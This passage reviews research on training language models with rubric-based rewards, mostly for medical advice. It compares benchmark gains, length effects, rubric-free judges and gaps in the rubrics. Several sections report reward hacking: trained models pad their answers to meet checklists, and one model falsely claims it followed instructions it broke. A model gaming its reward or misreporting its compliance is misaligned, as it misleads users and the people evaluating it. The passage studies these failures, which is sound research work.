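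The researchers used these rubrics to train three Qwen models on ordinary chat prompts. On BiGGen-Bench, which scores answers against criteria written by other people, the models gained 2.1 to 2.6 points, compared with 0.2 to 1.9 points when they were trained on rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt. The models gained more on AlpacaEval, where a judge compares whole answers, but partly because of answer length. The win rate of the 7-billion-parameter model rose by 19.3 points, or 9.5 after a correction for length. With an earlier rubric method called RocketEval, the correction reduced the gain from 14.4 points to 2.8.

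These tests are also not fully independent of the training. The training judge was GPT-4.1-mini and the test judge was GPT-4.1, so preferences the two models share could inflate the gains. The method also keeps the criteria that make a language model prefer one whole answer to another, and AlpacaEval measures much the same preference.

### Why the results differ

The findings conflict less than they seem to, because most of the favourable results are totals over many criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also found a 5.5-point rise in a total of this kind. The fall appeared only when the researchers scored the consensus criteria separately, and the headline results of the other three studies do not include separate scores for those criteria. A gain on HealthBench as a whole could hide the same fall.

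Results also depend on the subject. ProRubric scored models trained on other kinds of prompts against four general criteria of its own, such as avoiding repetition and adapting to the user. After training on the weighted sum, appropriateness on these criteria fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. A gain on chat benchmarks is therefore weak evidence of better medical advice.

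Training length may explain part of the difference with *ClinAlign*. Both studies used the same learning rate and number of answers per prompt, but Lyu and colleagues usually stopped within 20 steps, when performance levelled off. This may have avoided some of the harm caused by the weighted sum. Much of that harm had occurred by step 50, but the ProRubric researchers have no measurements between the start of training and then.

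The content of the training rubrics probably matters more. The RubricHub rubrics have 27 to 32 criteria per prompt, all of them positive, so a longer answer can almost always score higher. The *Health-SCORE* criteria include penalties for unsafe advice and a line against long or redundant answers. Yang and colleagues also added up the criteria, with equal weights, yet their model's answers shrank from an average of 683 tokens to 364. Training on the physicians' own HealthBench rubrics, which contain many penalties, shortened them to 425. Summing criteria therefore does not always produce bloated answers, and the damage in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* may depend on summing a long list of things to include.

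Shorter answers do not prove that the *Health-SCORE* model makes better decisions. Yang and colleagues warn that a model could still learn stock phrases or unnecessary disclaimers without writing longer answers. One of their 29 criteria rewards suggesting a visit to a healthcare provider, and a model can satisfy it with the same closing sentence in every answer.

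## Judging without a rubric

A model that has learned to cover many small points can score higher on any long checklist, even one written by someone new. Some researchers therefore test models without a rubric, using judges that are given no criteria, tasks with known answers, or tasks with instructions that a program can check.

### The same judges with and without the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues tested the model they had trained on medical prompts using rewards from GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger of their two training judges. This model and the starting model each answered 500 prompts. The reference panel then compared the answers, first using the rubric and then without it. Without the rubric, each judge saw every pair in both orders, and the researchers averaged the scores, because judges can favour an answer for its position.

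The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they didn't. The table includes only the 432 prompts on which neither comparison tied, so its totals differ slightly from these percentages.

| | Rubric-free judges prefer the starting model | Rubric-free judges prefer the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Judges with the rubric prefer the starting model | 51 | 8 |
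| Judges with the rubric prefer the trained model | 304 | 69 |

On 70% of these prompts, the judges chose the trained model when they had the rubric and the starting model when they did not. The rubric also barely helped judges tell which of the trained model's answers were good. Judges with the rubric preferred the trained model on 90% of the prompts where judges without it did too, and on 86% of the prompts where judges without it preferred the starting model.

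The rubric-free judges also rated every answer from 1 to 7 on five dimensions and gave an overall score. The researchers repeated this on HealthBench prompts. The table gives the average ratings, with changes calculated before rounding.

| Dimension | Medical prompts: starting model | Trained model | Change | HealthBench: starting model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | 4.60 | 5.44 | +0.84 |
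| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | 4.78 | 4.36 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | 5.42 | 4.04 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | 5.82 | 5.56 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | 5.11 | 5.14 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | 4.64 | 4.41 | −0.24 |

On the medical prompts, the trained model improved only in completeness, which a long list of required points rewards most directly. Its correctness score fell by the equivalent of nearly one more error per answer, on a scale where a 5 means one or two wrong claims and a 3 means three or four. All three judges also lowered the overall rating, by 0.74 to 1.39 points.

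In science, Mahmoud and colleagues used GPT-5.4 as the only rubric-free judge. The model trained with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge won 37.6% of comparisons with its starting model, the best result of the four runs. Its overall rating fell by 0.31, compared with 1.65 for the science model trained with the weaker GPT-4o-mini. In medicine, the rating fell by 0.95 with GPT-OSS-120B and 2.26 with GPT-4o-mini. The better training judge reduced the decline by more than half in medicine and about four-fifths in science, but no trained model beat its starting model.

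The HealthBench result is in the same direction but much weaker. On the 718 prompts where neither comparison ended in a tie, judges with the physicians' criteria preferred the trained model 68% of the time, while rubric-free judges preferred the starting model 57% of the time.

The researchers link the smaller effect to HealthBench's more balanced criteria, which include more penalties. That could explain why the judges with the rubric leaned less towards the trained model, but not why the rubric-free ratings fell less, because those judges never saw the criteria and the model had not trained on them. A more likely reason is that the answers differed. During training, they became 2.8 times as long on the medical prompts but only 1.7 times as long on HealthBench.

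### How much of the verdict is about length

The judges in this study had no list of points for each prompt, but they still had general standards. Their instructions were to mark down padding and drift, count false claims, and score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. These standards are sensible for medical advice, and applying them also means penalising the typical fault of a rubric-trained model.

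The ratings fell mainly because of conciseness. The average of the five dimensions fell by 0.79 on the medical prompts and by 0.24 on HealthBench. Excluding conciseness, it fell by only 0.26 on the medical prompts and rose by 0.05 on HealthBench. The judges did not calculate their overall scores this way, so these averages do not show what they would have concluded if they had ignored length. But a reader who doesn't mind long answers could reasonably call the HealthBench comparison a draw.

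Length also explains part of the fall in correctness, because the judges counted errors and a longer answer has more room for them. When the researchers followed individual prompts through training, answers that met a larger share of the presence criteria made more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more wrong claims (0.20), but the proportion of wrong claims did not change (−0.01). Counting errors is still defensible, since a patient may act on any one of them. But the result suggests that training made the model say more at about the same accuracy, rather than making it less knowledgeable.

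The general finding does not depend on this one prompt or training run. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used other judges and trained a different Qwen model, and its rubric-free judges also preferred the starting model. Mahmoud and colleagues could easily check how much their instructions influenced the judges by giving the same judges the saved answers and asking them only which is better.

### Small gains in a search task

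Rubric-free judges have also confirmed a gain from rubric training. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) at the asset manager Vanguard trained a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters to turn a user's question into a better search query. The model writes only the query. A fixed search system then finds passages, and another fixed model answers the question from them.

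The rubric came from human judgments of about 100 rewritten queries. The researchers turned the explanations into four criteria that apply to every query: it keeps the user's meaning, names the important people, places and terms, is specific, and is clean and well formed. A judge marks each criterion 0, 1 or 2. The reward combines this rubric score with a measure of whether the search found the known answer:

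$$R = a\,R_{\text{retrieval}} + (1-a)\,R_{\text{rubric}}$$

$R_{\text{retrieval}}$ is higher when more of the top three passages contain the answer and when those passages rank higher. The researchers tried values of 0.85, 0.70 and 0.55 for $a$, so the rubric score's weight in the reward ranged from 15% to 45%. Suppose a query earns 0.60 for retrieval and full marks on every criterion except naming the important terms, where it gets 1 out of 2. That criterion has a weight of 0.25, so the rubric score is 0.875. With $a$ at 0.70, the reward is 0.42 + 0.26, or 0.68.

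The test used about 9,000 held-out questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search-engine questions with known answers. Two judges from different model families, OpenCompass and Mistral-7B, rated the final answers from 1 to 10. The researchers had not used either judge in training, and they gave both the correct answer but not the criteria. They divided the ratings by 10.

| Passages retrieved | Judge | Trained on retrieval only | Trained on retrieval and rubric (three values of $a$) |
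|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | OpenCompass | 0.637 | 0.647 to 0.648 |
| 3 | Mistral-7B | 0.850 | 0.862 to 0.864 |
| 10 | OpenCompass | 0.644 | 0.650 to 0.654 |
| 10 | Mistral-7B | 0.860 | 0.867 to 0.868 |

The rubric helped in every row, but only by about a tenth of a point on the original ten-point scale. These gains are not independent, because all the comparisons at one search depth use the same retrieval-only model. If that model's single training run happened to turn out poorly, every comparison with it would show a gain. The paper gives no intervals for these scores. It also gives no rating for answers to the user's original, unrewritten question, so the judges' scores compare two trained models but don't show the effect of training as a whole.

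The researchers take the judges' disagreement as a sign that they scored independently. They measure it by the standard deviation between the two scores for each question, which averages 0.12. With two judges, this is half the gap between their scores. Mistral-7B's ratings were about 0.21 higher on average, and a constant difference of that size would by itself produce a standard deviation of about 0.11. The two judges could therefore share most of their opinions and still disagree this much.

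The search results are better evidence, because checking whether a passage contains the known answer doesn't require a judge. When given the original question, the search system put the answer in the top three passages 71.9% of the time. Training on retrieval alone left this unchanged, and adding the rubric raised it to between 73.6% and 74.0%.

These gains do not contradict the losses that Mahmoud and colleagues found, because the experiments differ in almost every relevant way.

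| | Mahmoud and colleagues, medical run | Bansal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Output of the trained model | A full answer to a medical question | A short search query |
| Rubric | A separate list for each prompt, mostly things to include | Four criteria for all queries, with marks lost for padding |
| Rest of the reward | Nothing | Whether the search found the answer, reduced for malformed or overlong queries |
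| Text that the judges rated | The trained model's own answer | An answer by another model, with instructions to be concise |
| Correct answer shown to the judges | No | Yes |
| Compared with | The starting model | A model trained on retrieval only |

The fourth row probably matters most. The query model cannot lengthen the answer that the judges read, so it can affect their ratings only by finding better passages. The study is therefore good evidence that a short rubric can usefully supplement an objective reward, but weak evidence about training a model to write long answers from checklists alone. Bansal and colleagues also present the method as a solution for fields such as finance, where no program can check the answer, but they tested it on general-knowledge questions that have known answers.

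### Science and mathematics questions

Exact-answer tests don't depend on a judge's opinion. *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues, 2026) used them to check a model whose other results were highly circular. The researchers, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, had GPT-OSS-120B write about 100,000 questions from scientific and technical documents, with a rubric of five to ten criteria for each. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the rubric rewards. The model saw only the question, while the training judge, GPT-OSS-20B, also saw the passage the question was based on.

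On held-out questions with the same judge and kind of rubric, the model's score rose from 26.1% to 71.7%. A version that had only imitated answers drawn from the same documents scored 41.8%. The trained model came close to GPT-OSS-120B, which had written the rubrics.

The researchers then gave the starting and trained models four tests not drawn from these documents. GSM8K contains school-level word problems, and MATH contains harder competition problems. GPQA Diamond, the science test that Gunjal and colleagues used, is a subset of the four-option questions in GPQA Main. The last column is a rough estimate of the uncertainty in each gain due to the number of questions, treating the two models' scores as independent samples.

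| Test | Questions | Starting model | Trained model | Gain | Approximate standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 84.5% | 85.4% | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| MATH | 5,000 | 50.1% | 52.9% | 2.8 | 1.0 |
| GPQA Main | 448 | 25.2% | 33.9% | 8.7 | 3.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 24.2% | 32.3% | 8.1 | 4.5 |

The gains on MATH and GPQA Main are nearly three times their standard errors, so the choice of questions is unlikely to explain them. The gain on GSM8K could easily be due to chance. On GPQA Diamond, the trained model answered 64 questions correctly and the starting model 48, but this is not a separate confirmation because every Diamond question is also in GPQA Main.

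The researchers chose which checkpoint to test by its rubric score rather than its results on the four tests, which avoids picking one that happened to do well on them. This choice also means the rubric score was at least some guide to improvement elsewhere, which is the strongest evidence in the paper that the 46-point rise was not all exploitation.

It is harder to say how much of the improvement was real. The starting model's GPQA scores were at the level of random guessing, which is 25% with four options. A rise from there could come from better scientific reasoning or from ending more reliably with a clear choice, and accuracy alone does not separate the two. Even after training, the model got two-thirds of the GPQA Diamond questions wrong, although its rubric score was close to that of a model 15 times its size.

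The study also cannot show that the rubrics caused the gains. The researchers did not run the four tests on the model trained by imitation, and they did not train a model on the same questions with a different reward, such as an overall mark. Hundreds of training steps on technical questions might have helped with either reward. Gunjal and colleagues did make such a comparison and found a smaller gain from rubrics on GPQA Diamond. Bhattarai and colleagues acknowledge that they have one training run and no intervals, and that they cannot rule out exploitation of the judge because they used one judge family throughout.

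### Instructions that a program can check

A program can check whether an answer follows some instructions, such as to write in lowercase or use no more than 100 words. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, used such checks to compare reward models, the systems that score answers during training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 21,600 prompts, once with each of four reward models.

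Two of these, Rubric-RM and Rubric-ARM, came from earlier papers that Liu and Wang had co-written. Each writes criteria for a prompt, reads two answers side by side and picks the better one. The other two are versions of a new system, ReVeR. It divides the criteria into hard rules, which an answer meets or breaks, and principles, which it satisfies to a degree. Its judge scores each answer separately and can write a short program to count words or letters. The reward is

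$$S = h + \frac{\bar{p}}{101}$$

Here $h$ is the number of hard rules that the answer meets, and $\bar{p}$ is its average score on the principles, from 0 to 100. The second term is always below 1, so high scores on the principles can't make up for a broken rule. An answer that meets three hard rules and scores 80 and 60 on two principles gets 3.69, while one that meets two hard rules and scores 100 on both principles gets 2.99. In the ordinary weighted sum, high scores on the principles can outweigh a broken rule.

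IFEval contains 541 prompts with checkable instructions, and MulDimIF contains 1,200 that combine several constraints. Arena-Hard, which compares whole answers, also reports a score adjusted for style (length and formatting).

| Training reward | IFEval, all instructions met | MulDimIF | MulDimIF capitalisation constraints failed | IFEval answers claiming compliance | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard, adjusted for style |
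|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 72.1% | 51.7% | 4% | 1 | 52.9 | 53.1 |
| Rubric-RM | 75.0% | 51.3% | 34% | 1 | 56.0 | 54.0 |
| Rubric-ARM | 63.4% | 39.3% | 63% | 56 | 62.0 | 55.6 |
| ReVeR | 76.0% | 58.7% | 7% | 2 | 52.5 | 52.5 |
| ReVeR, retrained rubric writer | 76.0% | 55.6% | 4% | 2 | 56.0 | 54.6 |

Training with Rubric-ARM led the model to write that it had followed the instructions. The number of answers with an explicit claim of compliance rose from 1 to 56 on IFEval and from 14 to 228 on MulDimIF. But the trained model failed 63% of the capitalisation constraints.

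The two habits may be connected. Suppose a user asks for a reply entirely in lowercase. The model writes one, then adds a bold heading and a final sentence stating that the response meets every requirement. The capital letters in those additions break the rule. In support of this explanation, the model regained 12 points under IFEval's looser scoring, which also accepts an answer that complies once the first line, the last line or the bold formatting is removed.

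A judge that only reads an answer has trouble catching this, and a claim of compliance can sway it. In an example from Liu and Wang, the user wanted a reply with the letter p at least 15 times. One answer contained 16 and the other 13. Rubric-ARM and ReVeR both wrote the right rule. ReVeR counted the letters with a program and chose the correct answer in all six runs. Rubric-ARM read the answers and chose the wrong one in all six, once on the grounds that only that answer met the rule.

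Rubric-ARM's test results before it was used in training showed no sign of the problem. On 11 sets of answer pairs with known preferences, it chose the better answer 66.3% of the time on average, more often than any other rubric-based reward model except ReVeR. Liu and Wang also used it to train a model with DPO, a milder method that uses a fixed collection of good and bad answers from the starting model, and the IFEval score rose slightly, to 73.9%. The problem appeared only when the model kept producing new answers and receiving new rewards, which let it learn to do more of what Rubric-ARM overrated.

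ReVeR's results are partly circular too, because its training judge and the two instruction tests all use programs. This is less of a problem than using the same language model judge for training and testing, because a correct letter count is correct in both. But the conclusion covers only instructions that a program can check. Liu and Wang also trained each model only once, and ReVeR did little better than the starting model on Arena-Hard.

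### Where rubric-free judges go wrong

The Arena-Hard results are a reason for caution about the rubric-free half of this evidence. The model trained with Rubric-ARM gained 9.1 points on Arena-Hard, more than any other, although it had become clearly worse at following instructions. Adjusting for style reduced the gain to 2.5 points, so most of it was associated with the length and formatting of the answers. After training, the model opened 117 of its 541 IFEval answers with a heading or a bold line, compared with 17 before.

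The opposite happened in the medical comparison, where judges told to penalise padding strongly preferred the shorter answers. Rubric-free judges' preference for length varies with the model, the prompt and the subject, so a researcher cannot correct for it once. Readers need at least a raw figure and a length-adjusted one, and *Rubrics on Trial* reported both. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two judges with the same task reached opposite verdicts on whether the ProRubric model was better than its starting model.

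Comparing answers in pairs also misses any fault that both answers share, because the judge only picks the better one. A longer judge prompt would not fix this. If neither answer to the vomiting question mentions blood, the one with the clearer layout wins and the missing warning is not recorded.

Liu and Wang saw a related effect when they retrained ReVeR's rubric writer, rewarding it when its rubrics led the judge to choose the answer that people had preferred. Average accuracy on the 11 sets of pairs rose from 68.1% to 69.1%. But on instruction-following prompts, agreement with expert-written rubrics fell from 46.3 to 38.1 out of 100. The rubrics lost explicit requirements, such as writing entirely in Spanish, and gained general ones about qualities such as accuracy. A yes-or-no rule doesn't help the judge choose between two answers that both obey it, so training only on preferences gives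 little reward for keeping the rule.

### What exact answers leave out

Exact-answer tests such as GSM8K and GPQA avoid these problems by testing only whether a model reaches a known answer. They don't measure the skills that rubrics were meant to reward, such as deciding which advice is urgent, explaining it to a frightened parent and leaving out what does not help. A model could correctly choose "vomiting blood" as the warning sign from four options in an exam and still leave that warning until the second page of a reply to a patient.

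In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the model that learned by imitating high-scoring answers became better at giving appropriate advice but worse at MedQA, a medical exam. This training method did best on the consensus criteria, but a reader who saw only the exam result would have rejected it.

Program-checked instructions are closer to ordinary use, since people ask for lowercase text or a word limit. But the program ignores everything else about the answer. It would pass an answer that recommended antibiotics for a stomach virus in fewer than 100 lowercase words, and it would fail a good answer with one stray heading. The 12 points that the Rubric-ARM model regained under looser scoring came from answers that followed their instructions except for an extra line, which many users would not have minded.

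## Faults that training rubrics and benchmark rubrics have in common

When a benchmark rubric and a training rubric have different authors, the benchmark is an independent test only of what its author thought to check. If neither rubric has a criterion for length or invented facts, answers that have become longer and less accurate can score well on both. Several research groups have audited rubrics and found similar gaps in those written by language models and those written by physicians.

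### More weight on what to include than on what to avoid

Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model sort 12,956 criteria from 500 of their medical prompts by what the judge has to check. They did the same for HealthBench. The table gives each category's share of the total weight and the change in how often the model met the category's criteria after training under the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B.

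| Category | Weight in training rubrics | Change after training (points) | Weight in HealthBench | Change after training (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | +23.4 | 4.7% | +8.6 |
| Lists several items | 17.9% | +18.1 | 12.6% | +10.7 |
| States a specific fact | 49.4% | +12.5 | 31.6% | +8.6 |
| Includes a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | +34.9 | 18.6% | +10.8 |
| Has a certain style or format | 11.3% | +5.7 | 8.6% | +1.2 |
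| **All presence criteria** | **90.2%** | **+14.9** | **76.1%** | **+8.7** |
| Is factually correct | 3.6% | +2.9 | 7.8% | +4.7 |
| Avoids something specified | 5.0% | −6.3 | 14.7% | −4.5 |
| **All absence criteria** | **8.6%** | **−2.0** | **22.5%** | **−0.3** |

HealthBench, written by physicians, and the training rubrics, written by language models, both put most of their weight on presence criteria. The researchers suggest this is because a rubric writer can list the facts an answer should contain but not all the ways it can go wrong. A physician can write "mentions dehydration" before seeing any answers, but would have to foresee an invented interaction between ginger tea and a blood-pressure drug to penalise it.

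*ClinConsensus* also leaves explicit penalties for unsafe advice to future work. The 141 physicians who built it gave every case 30 equally weighted criteria. When other physicians wrote their own answers to 285 of the cases, the answers met an average of about 10 of the 30 criteria. A model can therefore raise its score considerably by adding material that most physicians would leave out.

The weights determine how much a lower score on one type of criterion reduces the total. In the training rubrics, a fall of ten points on the absence criteria lowers the total by less than one point, which the model can recover by meeting one more presence criterion in a hundred. To offset the same fall in HealthBench, the model would need to meet about three more in a hundred. The total in Mahmoud and colleagues' run rose by 13.5 points, and almost all of that came from presence criteria.

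The share of correctness criteria that the model met even rose after training, by 2.9 points, and by 4.7 points on HealthBench, but judges without a rubric rated its factual correctness lower on both sets of prompts. A criterion such as "contains no medically incorrect statements" doesn't name a fact for the judge to check, so it may do little to catch a specific error.

This evidence is correlational, as the researchers say. On individual prompts, answers that met more presence criteria were also longer (a correlation of 0.53), while absence criteria showed no such relationship. But the runs all used rubrics with the same imbalance, so they cannot show that a more balanced rubric would have prevented the harm. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the harm to adding up points instead.

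### Charging the model for unneeded sentences

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, tried changing the reward. They first trained Qwen2.5-7B on the usual weighted sum and found nearly the same pattern, with presence criteria up 15.0 points and absence criteria down 3.2. This is more a replication than an independent discovery, because they used the same starting model and medical training set as Mahmoud and colleagues, though with a different training judge.

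Their reward, called FORK, combines the rubric score with a measure of how much of the answer was worth writing. A language model splits the answer into units of about one sentence. Each criterion then has one point of credit to share equally among the sentences that address it, so if four sentences all recommend sips of fluid, each gets a quarter of a point. A sentence counts as needed if its total credit reaches a threshold that the judge sets for that answer. The judge also marks whether each sentence is factually correct. Precision $P$ is the share of sentences that are both needed and correct, and $C$ is the ordinary weighted share of criteria met. The reward is

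$$r = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,C}{\beta^2 P + C}$$

where a $\beta$ above 1 gives more importance to $C$. Suppose one answer to the vomiting question meets 80% of the rubric in 20 sentences, of which five are needed and correct. Another meets 65% in eight sentences, of which six are needed and correct. The ordinary reward prefers the first answer, 0.80 to 0.65. With $\beta$ at 1, FORK prefers the second, 0.70 to 0.38.

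The researchers compared FORK with several other remedies. GPT-5.4 scored the answers on the HealthBench criteria. It also used Mahmoud and colleagues' rubric-free instructions to compare whole answers with the starting model's.

| Training reward | HealthBench criteria met | Preferred to starting model, HealthBench | Preferred to starting model, medical test set | Answer length on medical test set (characters) |
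|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 13.4% | | | 2,432 |
| Weighted sum | 25.9% | 7.1% | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Absence criteria given more weight | 25.7% | 6.3% | 8.5% | 9,106 |
| General criteria for necessity and correctness added | 26.1% | 18.5% | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| OnlineRubrics (new criteria at every step) | 25.7% | 22.1% | 10.6% | 8,736 |
| Judge's overall preference | 22.8% | 71.6% | 65.4% | 3,584 |
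| FORK ($\beta$ = 1) | 25.2% | 74.1% | 68.0% | 3,533 |

The models trained with the weighted sum and with FORK got almost the same HealthBench score, but GPT-5.4 preferred the weighted-sum model to the starting model 7% of the time and the FORK model 74% of the time. The baseline figures in the paper's abstract, 10.6% and 22.1%, are for OnlineRubrics. The gap between FORK and the ordinary weighted sum is larger.

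Giving the absence criteria more weight barely helped, which is evidence against the simplest interpretation of the imbalance. The existing absence criteria may name the wrong faults, so weighting them more heavily would not reduce padding. FORK does not require anyone to foresee the fault, because it examines every sentence.

FORK uses the same rubric to decide which sentences are needed. If the rubric mistakenly omits pregnancy, a sentence that asks about it earns no credit and lowers the reward. The win rates are also partly circular, because the rubric-free instructions tell the judge to mark down padding and count errors, which is close to what FORK rewards. The result held under a second set of instructions, with win rates of 85% and 89%. On the medical test set, the training judge also gave FORK the highest win rates of the methods compared, but this is not an independent check because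 the same judge supplied the rewards.

### Errors that leave the score unchanged

A more direct way to find what a rubric misses is to put a known error into an answer and see whether the score falls. Farrow, Li and colleagues did this in *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), using 500 HealthBench questions, LiveMedBench (a large set of clinical cases) and HealthBench Professional (OpenAI's 2026 benchmark of 525 tasks drawn from clinicians' conversations with a chatbot).

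OpenAI's o3 model wrote the original answers. Two language models then decided which of 13 types of error, such as a wrong dose, a fabricated study or a treatment that is unsafe for the patient, could apply to each answer. Another model inserted one error and left the rest unchanged. A program checked the edit, and a language model checked that the error could affect diagnosis or treatment. The researchers then scored both versions with the benchmark's own rubric and judging set-up.

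Twelve clinical reviewers, including five doctors, examined 117 of the HealthBench pairs, with two reviewers for each. In 80.3% of the reviews, they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or the patient's care. The two reviewers agreed on 69% of the pairs. They disagreed most over error types such as overconfidence, which may matter without changing what a doctor does next.

On all three benchmarks, the most common outcome was a tie between the original, correct version and the corrupted one. The researchers summarise the results with a paired AUROC, which is the share of pairs in which the original scored higher plus half the share of ties. A value of 1 means that the original always scored higher, and 0.5 means that the rubric does not distinguish the two versions. HealthBench reached 0.599, which, given how common ties were, implies that the original scored higher in fewer than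 40% of pairs. HealthBench Professional was close to chance, probably in part because it has only about two criteria per question, compared with 11 in the HealthBench sample.

On HealthBench, the rubrics favoured the original in most pairs for only three of the 13 error types. Reviewers strongly agreed that wrong doses and wrong cut-off values could change a patient's care, yet the rubrics were among the worst at detecting them. A response can meet a criterion for recommending a drug even if it gives a hundred times the safe dose. When the researchers re-graded 2,039 HealthBench pairs with judges from Google and Z.ai, ties were still the most common result, so most of the misses come from omissions in the rubrics, not one judge's errors.

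The rubrics did better when a criterion named the fact that the error changed. In a separate test on pairs of correct and false medical answers, removing the fact-checking criteria from a set of very specific rubrics raised ties on the hardest pairs from 3.6% to 39%. Adding a criterion for each of the 13 error types also helped. The new criteria caught 91% of fabricated evidence and 62% of treatment errors, but the researchers knew which errors they had inserted, and the judge often flagged real studies as fabricated.

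In 380 pairs whose rubric scores were tied, checking each claim against search results flagged about 78% of the inserted errors. It also flagged at least one claim in 55% of the original answers, but without an independent check it is unclear how many of those claims were real mistakes.

The study implies that a model's HealthBench score can rise even as the model makes dangerous errors more often. If a trained model gains nine points by covering more topics but also starts to get doses wrong, its score will probably reflect most of the nine points and little of the harm. It is unclear from the study how often this happens. The researchers planted errors one at a time in answers from a model that had not been trained on rubrics, and real errors may be easier or harder to catch.

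### Bundled and rigid criteria

The criteria a rubric does contain can also be faulty. Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, had language models label the 1,135 criteria of HealthBench Professional using an existing list of rubric faults. GPT-5.4 flagged 29.6% as bundled, meaning one criterion contains several requirements that could be scored separately. It flagged 65.4% as misaligned or rigid, meaning they grade the wrong thing, assume something false or demand something too narrow.

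These shares depend heavily on the judge that detects the faults. Across five judges, the share of bundled criteria ranged from 11.4% to 29.6%, and the share of rubrics that a model could game ranged from 1.6% to 41.9%. The judges disagreed about which criteria were faulty, with an average kappa of 0.08 to 0.30 depending on the fault (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect). Models agreed much better on whether an answer met a criterion, with a kappa of 0.74 to 0.88. When at least three of the five judges had to agree on a fault, the shares fell to 11.3% for bundled criteria and 55.9% for misaligned or rigid ones.

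The second figure is still hard to interpret because the definition covers narrow requirements that the user did not ask for. A parent who asks how to bring down a fever has not asked for a list of emergency signs, but a good physician would include them and write a criterion for them. Clinicians would have to review the flags before the 55.9% could be read as an error rate.

The evidence on bundling is better because the researchers tested its effect on scores. Suppose a criterion gives eight points for mentioning "at least one of" four warning signs. An answer that mentions only blood in the vomit earns all eight, but it would earn two if the criterion were split into four worth two points each. If the original criterion requires "all of" the signs, the same answer earns nothing, and splitting raises its score to two. Dixit and Hosseini split every such criterion this way and had the same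 judge re-grade the same answers.

As expected, splitting "at least one of" criteria lowered scores by 8 to 16 points in the conversations that contained them, depending on the answers and the judge, while splitting "all of" criteria raised scores by 19 points. Splitting both kinds across the whole benchmark lowered the scores of six models by 0.6 to 2.9 points and did not change the models' ranking under either of two judges. On MentalHealthBench, where over half of the "at least one of" criteria are penalties, splitting raised most scores slightly.

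The effect is too small to threaten a comparison between models that are far apart. It is about the same size as many gains in the training literature, though, so a two-point rise on HealthBench Professional could depend on the punctuation of the lists in its criteria. Dixit and Hosseini compared ready-made models, but training could make the effect larger, because a model trained on bundled criteria may learn that one item from each list is enough. "All of" criteria have a related weakness. Mahmoud and colleagues found that training judges often credit answers that meet only some of the parts.

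### Adjusting scores for length

HealthBench Professional has a built-in correction for one of these faults. As the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes it, the adjusted score is

$$s_{\text{adjusted}} = s - c\,(\ell - 2000)$$

where $s$ is the rubric score on a scale from 0 to 1, $\ell$ is the length of the answer in characters and $c$ is $2.94\times10^{-5}$. An answer of 5,000 characters loses about 0.09, and one of 1,000 characters gains about 0.03.

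The value of $c$ comes from measuring how much extra length raises the score. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) draws on OpenAI's approach, having models answer the same questions at different levels of verbosity and fitting a line to the scores and lengths. On its benchmark, each extra 1,000 characters raised the score by 0.058, compared with 0.029 on HealthBench Professional. The KMed report uses 0.078 for HealthBench Hard. Because the effect of length differs between rubrics, a correction for one benchmark does not fit another.

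Correcting scores for answer length can reverse a ranking. On HealthBench Hard, KMed-31B scored 25.3 out of 100 after the correction and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol scored 41.2. KMed-31B's answers averaged about 4,100 characters and GPT-5.6-sol's about 1,700. Those lengths and the corrected scores imply that KMed-31B led by about 42 to 39 before the correction.

The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how much length contributed to a trained model's gain. In the medical run by Mahmoud and colleagues, the HealthBench score rose from 0.212 to 0.308 while answers grew from 2,067 to 3,444 characters. The extra length would account for 0.04 of the 0.096 gain at the HealthBench Professional rate, and for 0.108, more than the whole gain, at the HealthBench Hard rate. Neither rate comes from this model or these prompts, so the calculation shows only that the estimate depends on the rate.

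A rubric could give longer answers higher scores even if the judge has no preference for length, so a length adjustment may not be correcting a bias in the judge. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found that, within a single question, longer answers scored higher with all six judges tested, with median correlations of 0.60 to 0.74. But a model whose answers averaged about 520 characters scored no better than one whose answers averaged about 230, with mean scores of 0.868 and 0.875 respectively. The judges seemed to reward the criteria an answer covered, and covering more of them usually takes more words. However, these answers were far shorter than typical medical advice, and a difference in skill between the two models could have hidden a preference for length. If the finding holds for longer answers, changing the judge will not remove the advantage of length.

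In *MDIA*, Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026) object to the adjustment because of their experience with their own product. Their company, TietAI, built a medical assistant from several language model steps, mostly using Google's Gemini models. They told it to cut filler but keep doses, warning signs and other clinical details, and the average answer shrank from 4,383 to 2,789 characters.

| Judge | Longer answers | Shorter answers | Change |
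|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.6166 | 0.6272 | +0.0106 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.6771 | 0.6585 | −0.0186 |

The two judges disagreed on whether the shorter answers were better. Both score changes are smaller than the uncertainty in the scores, about 0.02, so the disagreement could be noise. Gemini 2.5 Pro may also favour text by other Gemini models.

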